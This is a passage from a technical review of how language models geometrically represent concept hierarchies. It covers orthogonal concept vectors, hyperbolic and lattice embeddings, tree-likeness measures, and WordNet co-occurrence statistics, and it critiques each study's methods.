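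They tested these ideas on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words were much better aligned than those between random pairs. Most concepts were nearly perpendicular to one another after whitening, apart from related ones such as different verb forms. A direction computed only from pairs of French and Spanish words also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia. When they added the gender vector to the model's representation of the context "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen". When they added more of the vector, "king" dropped out of the top five.

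### A stricter requirement for hierarchies

Many concepts have no natural opposite with which to form pairs. "Dog", for example, has no non-animal counterpart, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the Golden Gate Bridge as another case. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a concept by the set of tokens that have the attribute. Mammal is subordinate to animal because every token in the set for mammal is also in the set for animal.

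They then strengthen the requirement on a concept's vector. As before, adding the animal vector must make animals more likely without affecting separable concepts. It must now also preserve the relative probabilities of concepts subordinate to animal, such as mammal and bird. If adding the vector made mammals more likely relative to birds, the vector would be a mixture of animal and mammal.

Adding a vector v to the context vector multiplies the weight of each token y by exp(v·g(y)), and the model then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In this invented example, the context is "In the garden I saw a", and only four continuations are possible. The first vector multiplies the weights of both animals, "fox" and "owl", by 4. The second multiplies the weight of "fox" by 8 and that of "owl" by 2.

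| Next word | Before | First vector added | Second vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| owl | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| rose | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| bench | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Both vectors make an animal more likely. The first keeps "fox" three times as likely as "owl", while the second makes it twelve times as likely. A vector avoids this side effect for every pair of animals only if it has the same inner product with every animal word. Park and colleagues apply the same reasoning to pairs of non-animals, such as "rose" and "bench", so all non-animal words must share an inner product too. Since adding the same vector to every unembedding doesn't change the probabilities, we can choose the origin so that the inner product for non-animal words is zero.

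By their magnitude theorem, if a unit vector u satisfies the requirement for animal, then u·g(y) equals the same positive constant b for every animal word and 0 for every other word. "Cat" and "dog" therefore have the same projection onto u. This makes b a natural length for the concept's vector, and they choose it because it places the vector's tip where all the animal words project onto its line. Without lengths, an expression such as mammal − animal would have no definite meaning, because the result of subtracting one direction from another depends on the lengths chosen.

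### From side effects to right angles

Their main theorem states that a parent's vector is perpendicular to the parent-child difference. For example, animal is perpendicular to mammal − animal. They argue that adding mammal − animal to the context vector raises the odds of mammals against other animals, while adding animal must leave those odds unchanged. If the two vectors were not perpendicular, they say, adding animal would change those odds.

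The last step depends on the coordinates as well as the requirement. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "rock" at (0, 0), "owl" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (1, 1). The animal vector (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 with both animals and 0 with "rock", and the mammal vector (0, 1) has an inner product of 1 with "dog" and 0 with the others. Neither vector has side effects, but the mammal vector minus the animal vector, (−1, 1), has a cosine of −0.71 with the animal vector. The earlier results about causal inner products don't exclude this, because they concern separable concepts.

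Whitening nearly repairs the argument for a large vocabulary. In whitened coordinates, the inner product of two vectors equals the covariance of their inner products with random words, and for ideal concept vectors these take only two values each. If animal words make up a share p of the vocabulary and mammal words a share q, the cosine between animal and mammal − animal works out as

cos = −√[ q(p − q) / ((1 − q)(1 − p + q)) ]

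For p = 0.02 and q = 0.01, this is −0.01, which is close enough to zero to count as perpendicular. The theorem therefore holds approximately for ideal vectors of concepts that cover a small part of the vocabulary. However, the calculation uses only the fact that one set of words contains the other, not their meanings.

Other right angles follow from the first. If mammal − animal and bird − animal are both perpendicular to animal, then so is bird − mammal. The difference plant − animal is also perpendicular to bird − mammal. Along a chain such as organism, animal, mammal, each difference is perpendicular to the one before it, so the squared lengths add up as in Pythagoras' theorem.

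### A three-level tree in coordinates

The organism tree makes this concrete. Suppose that every word for a living thing names a kind of flower, tree, bird or fish, and that these words have the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) respectively. All other words are at the origin. The ideal concept vectors are then

| Concept | Vector | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| organism | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
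| plant | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 8 |
| animal | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 8 |
| flower | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 16 |
| tree | (0, 4, 0, 0) | 16 |
| bird | (0, 0, 4, 0) | 16 |
| fish | (0, 0, 0, 4) | 16 |

"Owl" and "pike" both have an inner product of 8 with animal, and "oak" has 0, as the magnitude theorem requires. The vector for bird is the sum of three perpendicular parts:

- organism: (1, 1, 1, 1)
- animal − organism: (−1, −1, 1, 1)
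- bird − animal: (0, 0, 2, −2)

Their squared lengths are 4, 4 and 8, which add up to 16. The second and third parts have the same signs as the split modes, so in this example the two accounts predict the same directions and differ only over the cause.

Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope to use them to find separate directions for animal and bird, but in the example these directions have a cosine of 0.71, so they are hard to tell apart. Park and colleagues conclude that it might be better to look for animal and bird − animal, which are perpendicular.

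The vectors for bird and fish are the ends of a line segment. If the tree also included mammals, the three vectors would form a triangle. On a single line, moving the representation could not make mammals more likely without also changing the odds of birds against fish, so a model that can produce any combination of probabilities for the three needs a second dimension. Four kinds need a third dimension and form a tetrahedron. In general, k mutually exclusive kinds form a simplex with k corners. All the corners have the same component along the parent's vector, so the simplex is perpendicular to it.

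A whole hierarchy then consists of simplices perpendicular to one another, with one for plant and animal and others for the kinds of each. In the proceedings version, Park and colleagues use the broader term polytope for any shape spanned by a set of concept vectors. An arbitrary set such as dog, sandwich and running also has a polytope, but they claim a simplex only for sets whose probabilities the model can adjust freely.

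### Estimating the vectors

To test the theory, Park and colleagues listed the words in each WordNet synset and in all synsets below it. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, and kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary. That left 957 synsets, 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs. They also merged any parent that had only one child with that child, and kept one parent where a synset had several.

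The simplest estimate of a concept's vector is the average m of its whitened word vectors. The magnitude theorem suggests a better one, because all words of the concept should project to the same point. Park and colleagues therefore use a form of linear discriminant analysis, which gives less weight to directions in which the concept's own words vary a lot:

u = C⁻¹m / ‖C⁻¹m‖, concept vector = (u·m) u

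Here C is the covariance matrix of the concept's word vectors. A list of 50 words can't determine a matrix with 2,048 rows, so they use the Ledoit-Wolf method, which shrinks the measured covariances towards those of a cloud that is equally wide in all directions. (They also tried the plain average, and the projections of the words onto it varied more.)

### The tests

First, they computed each vector from 70 percent of the concept's words and projected the remaining 30 percent onto it. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words with the attribute and 0 for other words. For most concepts, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings, giving each word some other word's vector, the held-out words also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that most WordNet categories have a direction in Gemma that generalizes to new members.

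The second test checks for side effects. Park and colleagues took the contrast between two parent concepts, scaled it to unit length and computed how much adding it would change the log-odds between pairs of words. The change is the same in every context, so the test doesn't require generating text. The table gives means and standard deviations over all pairs.

| Vector added | Change for its own pairs | Subordinate pairs | Change for subordinate pairs |
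|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the side effects are tiny compared with the intended effect. But the definition requires that the odds not change for any pair, and a standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile typically rise or fall by a factor of about three. The vectors were also estimated from the complete word lists, which include the test words.

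Next, they compared the cosine between each pair of noun concepts with their distance in WordNet. In the heat maps, concepts close together in WordNet, including siblings, had similar vectors. After shuffling, parents still resembled their children because parent and child shared words, but siblings no longer resembled each other, so the similarity between siblings must come from the word vectors.

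Park and colleagues count this similarity as a success of their theory because mammal and bird both contain the animal vector, but ideal vectors that share a component need not be similar. In the four-dimensional example, bird and fish share the animal vector but are perpendicular, because their remaining parts point in opposite directions. Whitening extends this beyond the example, because it gives the cosine between two vectors the same sign as the covariance of their inner products with words. If only birds had a nonzero inner product with the bird vector, and only mammals with the mammal vector, no word would have a large inner product with both, so the covariance and the cosine would be slightly negative. A clearly positive cosine means that the inner products overlap, presumably because other animals also score fairly high on the bird vector. Adding that vector would then make "dog"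 more likely relative to "bench", which would violate the strict definition. Similarity that declines gradually with tree distance is closer to what Nava and Wyart assume about word counts.

The last test measures the predicted right angle directly. The cosine between the parent's vector and the parent-child difference was close to 0 for Gemma's noun and verb concepts, and the results for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same. When Gemma's vectors were centred but not whitened, the cosines were no longer close to 0.

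The first version of the paper had no shuffled controls, and Park agreed in a LessWrong discussion that it lacked sufficient baselines. The later version includes two baselines. One replaces the parent with a random concept, and the cosine becomes strongly negative. This shows that not all vectors in the test are perpendicular, but the cosine would be negative even if the random concept and the child were perpendicular, because the random concept takes the parent's place in the difference child − parent and is therefore subtracted.

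The other control, which uses the shuffled unembeddings, also gave cosines close to 0 with complete word lists. Park and colleagues explain this with a short calculation for random vectors, showing that nested word lists are enough to produce a right angle. They then drew a separate 70 percent sample for each concept, so that the child's list was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines for the real vectors remained close to 0, while those for the shuffled vectors fell to around −0.2. This is the best evidence among the orthogonality results that meaning contributes something beyond the overlap of the lists. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality and polytope results are trivial in high-dimensional spaces.

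### The scope of the claim

The theory applies to the final context vector and the unembeddings, because its derivation uses the formula that turns their inner products into probabilities. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open question, and whitening the unembeddings doesn't give suitable coordinates for those layers. Their word lists also contain only single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes relations such as the one between Babe Ruth and baseball player.

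If concept vectors without side effects exist, the theorems describe how they are arranged. Park and colleagues write that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is unlikely to find exact ones, and they expect the words of a concept to scatter around the predicted value. They don't try to explain why such vectors should exist even approximately, although they mention work by Yibo Jiang and colleagues that connects linear representations to a bias of gradient descent. The training objective doesn't require a single vector that raises the probability of all animals by the same factor. The functional account would therefore be compatible with a statistical explanation of where the vectors come from. The two conflict only if right angles appear where the word counts don't predict them, or if the taxonomy appears in the vectors without the right angles.

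## Accounts that use another geometry: inclusion, curved space and lattices

The "is a" relation is an order, meaning that it runs in one direction and is transitive. Every owl is a bird but not every bird is an owl, and because every bird is an animal, every owl is an animal. Inner products have neither property. The inner product of owl with bird equals that of bird with owl, and two vectors can both be close to a third without being close to each other. Some researchers therefore represent hierarchies with something other than the angles between directions.

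### Why trees fit curved space

In a binary tree, the number of nodes doubles at every level. Suppose we draw the root at the centre of a disc and put the nodes r links below it on a circle of radius r. The circumference of that circle is 2πr in the flat plane, but 2π sinh(r) in the hyperbolic plane, which has constant negative curvature (here −1). The hyperbolic circumference grows about as fast as eʳ.

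| Depth r | Nodes | Flat circumference | Per node | Hyperbolic circumference | Per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 0.98 | 466 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 | 0.06 | 69,198 | 68 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 126 | 0.0001 | 1.5 billion | 1,454 |

The flat circle soon gets crowded, unlike the hyperbolic one, which has more and more room. Extra dimensions would relieve the crowding, but they wouldn't make flat distances match those in the tree. *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning* (2024) illustrates this with leaves that are each one link from the root and therefore two links from each other. Flat space of any dimension can put three such leaves at most √3, or about 1.73, apart. In hyperbolic space, the distance is 1.79 with curvature −1 and 1.94 with curvature −25, and it approaches 2 as the curvature gets stronger. Even a two-dimensional hyperbolic disc can hold any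 tree with as little distortion as we like.

Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela introduced hyperbolic embeddings of taxonomies in 2017. They used the Poincaré ball, which represents hyperbolic space by the points with norm below 1. The distance between two points is

d(u,v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / [ (1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²) ] )

If two points lie in perpendicular directions from the centre and both have norm 0.1, the distance between them is 0.28, compared with 0.40 for the route through the centre. If both have norm 0.999, the distances are 14.5 and 15.2. Far from the centre, the direct route is only slightly shorter than the one through the centre, much as the path between two leaves of a tree has to go through their common ancestor.

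### Concepts as regions

Hyperbolic distance is still symmetric, so it doesn't determine which of two concepts is more general. One remedy is to read generality from the norm, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones near the boundary. Another is to represent each concept as a region and interpret "is a" as containment.

WordNet lists dog under both canine and domestic animal. In the order embeddings of Ivan Vendrov and colleagues (2016), each concept is a list of numbers, and one concept is a kind of another if each of its numbers is at least as large as the other's number in the same position. For example, animal could be (0, 0), canine (1, 0), domestic animal (0, 1), dog (1, 1) and wolf (2, 0). Dog then comes under both of its parents, wolf comes under canine but not domestic animal, and neither dog nor wolf comes under the other. In a box embedding, each concept is a rectangular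 box, and the box for dog lies where the boxes for canine and domestic animal overlap. Ganea and colleagues, in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (2018), used cones that open away from the centre of hyperbolic space. Dog would be a point inside the cones of both parents. General concepts lie nearer the centre, where the cones are wider and cover more.

In *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings*, Le, Roller and colleagues (2019) fitted such cones to relations they found in text. They searched for Hearst patterns, which are phrases like "animals such as dogs" and "dogs and other animals", and counted how often each pair of terms appeared in one. The resulting graph had gaps, because people rarely write, for example, that a long-tailed macaque is an entity. It also had errors, such as a cycle in which an area was a kind of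 spot, a spot a kind of commercial, a commercial a kind of promotion, and a promotion a kind of area. This cycle arose because some of these words have several senses.

Le and colleagues then adjusted the points so that each specific term fell inside the cone of its more general term. The penalty was the angle by which a point lay outside the cone. Nested cones can't form a cycle, and the missing long-range relations follow from the nesting. The embeddings did better than methods based on singular value decomposition, with less than a tenth as many dimensions.

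Their method uses information that M* lacks, because a Hearst pattern distinguishes the general term from the specific one, while M* is symmetric. But they chose the hyperbolic geometry, so their success doesn't imply that a language model trained in Euclidean space uses a curved geometry.

### Trees in flat space

A model with thousands of dimensions may not need curved space to represent a tree. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) describes a way to embed a tree in flat space. Each link gets its own random vector, and each node is the sum of the vectors on its path from the root. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two nodes is close to the number of links between them. With 2,048 dimensions, the typical error is about 3 percent. The three leaves that didn't fit before now fit, with a squared distance of 1 from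 the root and 2 from each other.

This embedding also encodes the direction of "is a", even though inner products are symmetric. A node's squared length is its depth, and its inner product with another node is the number of links that their paths from the root share. Node A is therefore below node B if their inner product equals B's squared length. Park and colleagues' ideal concept vectors have the same property. In the earlier four-dimensional example, bird and animal have an inner product of 8, which is the squared length of animal but half that of bird, so bird is below animal.

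Results from trained models also suggest that flat geometry may be enough. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used linear probes (small models trained to read a property from internal vectors) to recover depth and tree distance from language models solving synthetic tree-traversal tasks. They used the probes to locate a low-dimensional subspace, and removing it worsened performance. They found similar but weaker structure in mathematical reasoning. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which Limisiewicz and Mareček used a linear probe to test the language model BERT for depth and distance in WordNet. Curvature reduces the number of dimensions needed, but these tasks don't seem to require it.

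### Measuring how tree-like the vectors are

Gromov hyperbolicity tests for a tree without fitting one. We can divide four points into two pairs in three ways, and for each division we add the distances within the pairs. For bird, fish, flower and tree in the organism tree, the sums are 2 + 2 = 4, 4 + 4 = 8 and 4 + 4 = 8. In any tree, the two largest sums are equal. δ is half the difference between them, so it is zero for a tree. Researchers often report 2δ divided by the largest distance in the set. For the corners of a square, this relative value is 0.59, the maximum for straight-line distances.

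Menglin Yang, Ram Samarth B B and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, applied this measure to the token embeddings in each prompt of four arithmetic datasets. The averages were 0.08 to 0.10 for LLaMA-7B, 0.11 to 0.12 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 to 0.08 for LLaMA3-8B. For comparison, they report values of 0 for a tree, 0.62 for a random graph and 0.99 for a sphere. They conclude that the embeddings have a strong tree-like structure.

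None of these reference values accounts for the number of dimensions. LLaMA-7B's token vectors have 4,096 entries, and the distances between random Gaussian points in that many dimensions vary by only about 1 percent. The three sums are then almost equal for any four points, so δ is small even without a hierarchy. By a rough calculation, 50 random points would have a relative value of about 0.05, not far below the values for LLaMA3-8B. Real embeddings spread unevenly over their dimensions, which would raise the value for unstructured points.

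*Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025) includes the missing control, a comparison with Gaussian points of the same dimension, though for models trained on DNA. Vectors from HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 were more tree-like than the Gaussian points, but those from NT-500M human were less tree-like. A low δ alone is therefore poor evidence of a taxonomy.

Zhichao Yang, Yuanze Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured how tree-like the vectors are in every layer of ten models, using prompts about mathematics, code, pronouns and common misconceptions. They report that final layers are more tree-like than middle layers. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the median score was about 0.995 in the middle layers and between 0.55 and 0.68 in the last, where a lower score means more tree-like.

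These numbers are too large to come from the formula in their paper, which divides δ, not 2δ, by the largest distance. For straight-line distances, that ratio can't exceed 0.29, or 0.59 with the factor of 2. The comparison between layers is hard to interpret until somebody resolves this discrepancy. Besides, the points are the tokens of a prompt, which seldom form a taxonomy.

Local curvature is another possible measure. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) estimates significantly negative curvature in the token embeddings of GPT2, LLEMMA7B and MISTRAL7B, and *HELM* (2025) reports negative curvature that varies a lot between tokens. Neither result connects the curvature to "is-a" relations.

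### Does the norm measure generality?

Menglin Yang and colleagues also compared the norms of token embeddings. In all four models, five general words, including "animal" and "fruit", had a lower average norm than a group of more specific words, including "dog" and "apple". The averages were 3.77 and 4.00 in Gemma-7B, but nearly equal in LLaMA-13B, at 1.494 and 1.501.

Frequency is a simpler explanation. In the arithmetic datasets, the general words were on average more than twice as frequent as the specific ones. The smallest norms belonged to words like "to" and "is", which are very common but aren't hypernyms of anything. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier studies that found smaller norms for frequent tokens in general. Separating the explanations would require comparing hypernyms and hyponyms of equal frequency, as well as pairs like "dog" and "mammal"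 in which the specific word is probably more common.

Menglin Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned models with a hyperbolic version of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model's weight matrices. On arithmetic, average accuracy rose from 80.8 to 88.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 43.7 to 44.4 percent for LLaMA-7B. The hyperbolic version also adds nonlinear terms that depend on the norm of the input, and these could produce the gain whether or not the model represents a hierarchy.

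Models trained with hyperbolic geometry from the beginning don't necessarily use it either. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, examined seven published models that represent images and captions in hyperbolic space. Their designers intended general concepts to lie near the centre, with cones around the specific ones. All seven models kept their vectors so close to the centre that the curvature stretched distances by at most 2.2 percent. Most cones were so wide that nearly any concept fell inside them. Reducing the curvature widens the cones, and so lowers the training penalty without putting any concept in the right place. (The curvature also shrank when Kim and colleagues removed the penalty, so this is only part of the explanation.)

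In the published models, Kim and colleagues found no reliable tendency for a child to lie farther out than its own parent. Their test would usually have detected an effect of 13.5 percentage points but could have missed a smaller one. The largest difference they observed was about 5 points.

### The Lattice Representation Hypothesis

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, keeps flat space and linear directions but defines concepts by their attributes. The idea comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts with a table of objects and yes-or-no attributes. Here is a small one:

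| Object | Canine | Tame |
|---|---|---|
| dog | yes | yes |
| wolf | yes | no |
| cat | no | yes |
| owl | no | no |

A formal concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, where no other object has all those attributes. The table has four formal concepts. Canine contains dog and wolf, tame animal contains dog and cat, tame canine contains only dog, and animal contains every object and requires neither attribute. A more specific concept has more attributes and fewer objects.

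The meet of two concepts is the most general concept that falls under both, so the meet of canine and tame animal is tame canine. Their join is the most specific concept that includes both, here animal. Every pair of formal concepts has a meet and a join, so the concepts form a lattice. A concept in a lattice can have two parents, as tame canine does with canine and tame animal, but a concept in a tree can't.

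To find such a table in a language model, Xiong gives each attribute m a direction d and a threshold τ. An object with vector v has the attribute if v·d ≥ τ. The vectors that meet this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the intersection of their half-spaces. Adding an attribute cannot enlarge this intersection, so the region of a specific concept lies inside that of a more general one.

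Xiong proves that thresholds of this kind always produce a lattice. But so does any yes-or-no table, including one made from random vectors and random thresholds. The proof therefore shows that the concepts are consistent with one another, but not that they resemble human ones. Only the experiments can provide evidence that the hypothesis is true of language models.

### The WordNet experiments

Xiong used five parts of WordNet, ranging in size from 1,009 events to 7,704 plants. The language model GPT-4o proposed attributes for each part, such as "can fly" and "lays eggs", and labelled every concept with them. There were 100 attributes for the 7,342 animals. Xiong computed each concept's vector by averaging final-layer vectors over the tokens of its name and over its synonyms, then used linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separated the concepts with each attribute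 from those without it.

The first test measured how well the thresholds reproduced GPT-4o's labels, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For animals, the fitted directions scored 82.5 percent with LLaMA3.1-8B, 83.2 with Gemma-7B and 81.8 with Mistral-7B. Random directions scored about 45 percent, and a simpler method based on averages scored between 50 and 64. The fitted directions scored lower on events, at 70 to 72 percent.

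The second test concerned "is a" itself. Xiong described each concept by its profile π, the list of its inner products with the attribute directions, and scored how well concept A comes under concept B:

Inclusion(A, B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

The sums are over attributes, φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ), and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. An attribute that is strong in B gets more weight, and the score rises if A has it too. The table gives F1 for recovering WordNet's relations, with the simpler averaging method's F1 in brackets.

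| Domain | LLaMA3.1-8B | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 77.1 (66.7) | 75.1 (63.4) | 72.1 (64.9) |
| Plants | 70.4 (63.8) | 71.4 (60.9) | 57.1 (60.5) |
| Food | 75.4 (55.7) | 75.6 (50.6) | 62.0 (54.8) |
| Events | 68.3 (59.1) | 65.6 (55.6) | 61.8 (55.0) |
| Cognition | 69.6 (56.8) | 66.4 (53.4) | 61.1 (52.6) |

The fitted attributes did better in every case except plants in Mistral-7B, but it is less clear that the lattice is the reason. Xiong rescales each profile to length 1, so with 100 attributes a typical entry is about 0.1, and φ and σ are almost linear at that scale. The score for (A, B) is then approximately the sum of a constant, a term that stays the same when A and B are swapped, and a term proportional to the sum of A's entries. The predicted direction of "is a" therefore depends almost entirely on which concept has the larger sum. A lattice predicts that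 specific concepts have more attributes, but so would a single direction for specificity, similar to the scaling modes in Nava and Wyart's theory.

The tests of meet and join have a more basic problem, which is that Xiong's graded version reverses the definitions. It takes the smaller entries for the meet and the larger ones for the join. In the small table, canine has the profile (1, 0) and tame animal has (0, 1), so their meet is (1, 1), the larger entry each time, and their join is (0, 0), the smaller. The graded version still ranked the correct answers higher than either baseline did, on 200 pairs of concepts per domain. Its best candidates for the join of dog and wolf include "canine" and "predator", which are sensible, but also "pet". For the meet it lists "hound", "terrier" and "beagle", which are dogs but not wolves.

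### Direction and multiple parents

These accounts are attractive mainly because they have the direction of "is a" built in and allow a concept to have several parents. Other accounts also capture this direction. In the statistical account, scaling modes distinguish the levels of a tree, and Park and colleagues' vectors give an order when we compare inner products with lengths.

Concepts with more than one parent are a more serious problem for Nava and Wyart, whose kernel depends on distance in a tree, than for Park and colleagues. Park and colleagues define a concept by a set of words, and sets can overlap, so the word "dog" could have the full inner product with both the canine vector and the domestic animal vector.

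The difficulty affects few concepts, however. Xiong's animal data contain 7,473 hypernym links for 7,342 concepts, so at most about 2 percent of the animals can have an extra parent. For cognition, the limit is 7 percent. A theory of trees could therefore describe most of WordNet and still be wrong about concepts like dog. Xiong doesn't report separate results for concepts with several parents, though those results would test a lattice against a tree most directly.

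### Structure in the model or in the fit

Fitting a geometry to labelled concepts can create some of the structure that the experiment is meant to find. GPT-4o's labels already contain much of the taxonomy, since most birds have feathers and lay eggs. The attribute directions are fitted to those labels, so the profiles contain some of it too. The number of dimensions makes the problem worse, because in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can reproduce most arbitrary yes-or-no labellings of up to about 8,000 random points, which is more than the number of animals. Scores therefore mean little unless the test concepts were left out of the fitting. Xiong mentions a training set but doesn't explain how it was separated from the test concepts.

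An earlier result for BERT illustrates the danger. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* recounts that Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe to decide whether one word was a hypernym of another. Its accuracy was more than 90 percent when only the hypernym had not appeared in training, but fell below 60 percent, close to chance, when both words were new.

Nava and Wyart avoid most of this problem because they compute the predicted eigenvectors from the tree and the kernel, without adjusting them to each model's vectors. They also repeat the comparison after shuffling the vectors, either across the whole vocabulary or, more strictly, only within a tree. The stricter shuffle preserves every similarity in the set but assigns the vectors to the wrong words. The equivalent for Xiong's method would be to shuffle GPT-4o's labels among the concepts, fit the directions again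 and test them on new concepts. His random baseline doesn't do this, because its directions aren't fitted to the labels.

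## Whether word co-occurrence follows the taxonomy

The statistical account starts from the claim that words occur together in text less often, on average, the farther apart they are in WordNet. Nava and Wyart tested this on the English Wikipedia of November 2023.

### The decline with distance

Before counting pairs, they dropped articles with fewer than 500 words and deleted every word that WordNet doesn't list as a noun. Because of the deletion, their window of 16 words on each side covers a longer stretch of the original text. In "The hungry dog barked because she had forgotten the leash", "dog" and "leash" are seven words apart. After the deletion they are next to each other, so the pair gets a weight of 16 instead of 16/7 (about 2.3).

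For each tree distance from 0 to 6, they then sampled 5,000 pairs from their 11,735 concepts and averaged M*. They drew the first concept at random and the second from the candidates at that distance from it. This favours pairs whose first concept has few candidates, so they weighted each pair by the number of candidates.

The average fell roughly exponentially with distance in both the full WordNet graph and the pruned tree, so the pruning rules did not create the decline. It also fell when they rebuilt M* from only its leading eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, the part an embedding can reproduce.

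The exact shape of the curve is less certain. The power law 1.967 (1 + d)^(−2.153) was also fitted as an alternative to the exponential, and the two differ most at long distances.

| Tree distance | Exponential | Ratio to chance | Power law | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.572 | 1.80 | 0.442 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 0.166 | 1.18 | 0.185 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 1.01 | 0.062 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.030 | 1.03 |

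The measured average comes within one standard error of zero, so the data don't establish the theory's assumption that it stays positive at every distance.

Pairs that never occur together make this harder to judge. Their M* is −2 by definition, but Nava and Wyart store only the pairs that occur at least once, and software normally treats a missing entry as 0. They don't say which value they used in the averages. The exponential gives 0.048 at distance 3. If they used 0, and only 2.5 percent of the pairs at that distance never occurred together, counting those pairs as −2 would make the average negative. Rare words produce many such pairs. In a corpus with 50 billion counted pairs, two unrelated words that each have a frequency of one in a million would be expected to occur together 0.05 times.

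### What the average leaves out

The bands around the published curve are standard errors, which measure how precisely the average is known. They don't measure how much individual pairs differ. With 5,000 equally weighted pairs, a standard error of 0.01 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.7, larger than the drop from distance 1 to distance 2. If the values were normally distributed, a random pair at distance 2 would then have a higher M* than a random pair at distance 1 about a third of the time. (The figure of 0.01 is invented, but it shows how a smooth curve can hide a lot of scatter.)

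The filter for ambiguous words probably makes the decline look cleaner than it would in the whole vocabulary. It favours words closely tied to one sense, but it sets no minimum for how closely, and it doesn't remove a word's other uses from the text. If "crane" stands for the bird, its counts still include uses that refer to the machine.

Nava and Wyart also considered whether distance is the right variable. Words that are close in the tree often have a specific common ancestor, and perhaps that is why they occur together. To test this, they grouped the word pairs in each binary tree from their main experiments by the depth of the pair's common ancestor. M* still declined with distance within every group.

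This rules out the depth of the common ancestor as the only cause, but it leaves another explanation open. In any tree,

distance = depth of word 1 + depth of word 2 − 2 × depth of their common ancestor

When the common ancestor's depth is fixed, distance can increase only if the words become more specific. With organism as the common ancestor, for example, the distance is 2 for plant and animal, 3 for plant and bird, and 4 for flower and bird. More specific words also tend to be rarer, so missing pairs affect them more. Comparing the pair flower and tree with the pair flower and bird would be more informative, because all these words are on the same level.

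### Dog and wolf, dog and leash

Psychologists call the relation between dog and wolf taxonomic, because they are similar kinds of thing, and the relation between dog and leash thematic, because they belong to the same situations. WordNet records only taxonomic relations, but thematic ones also affect how often words occur together. Dog and leash are far apart in WordNet, yet they may well co-occur more often than dog and wolf.

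Nava and Wyart's model puts the excess for "dog" and "leash" in the noise term ε. But thematic associations are correlated rather than random, since "dog", "leash", "collar" and "kennel" all tend to occur with one another. If the entries of a matrix for 100 words have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error matrix stretches a unit vector by a factor of at most about 10. If the words instead share a theme that adds 0.5 to every pair, the maximum is about 50, because the errors no longer partly cancel. A theme can therefore produce a leading eigenvector of its own.

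Restricting the analysis to a tree of animals excludes words like "leash", but words within the tree can still share a theme. "Cow" and "hen" are both common in texts about farms, although the animals are not closely related.

Widening the context window shifts the balance from taxonomic similarity towards thematic association. Like "owl" and "bird", "dog" and "wolf" can have similar vectors without ever appearing together, if they share enough neighbours. In a window of one or two words, the neighbours of "dog" include "hungry" and "barked", which can apply to a wolf but not to a leash. A wide window covers most of the passage, so "dog" and "leash" share many neighbours.

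Nava and Wyart use a fairly wide window, although giving closer pairs more weight offsets this somewhat. They also delete other parts of speech, which removes words like "hungry" and "barked". M* follows the taxonomy even so, which counts in favour of their premise. However, an encyclopedia may be an especially favourable text, because its articles usually begin by stating what kind of thing their subject is.

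Word order matters as well. Skip-gram learns which words occur nearby but very little about their order, while a recurrent network reads words one at a time and predicts the next. The two produce different neighbours when trained on the same five million words of speech to children up to age three. For skip-gram, the words nearest to "snow" include "man", "white" and "melt", and those nearest to "fish" include "swim" and "glub". For the recurrent networks, the neighbours of "snow" are mostly other nouns, and those of "fish" are words for fish-like things. Skip-gram also groups kitchen items with food instead of with furniture and other household things. Its window was only three words wide, so a narrow window does not guarantee taxonomic neighbours.

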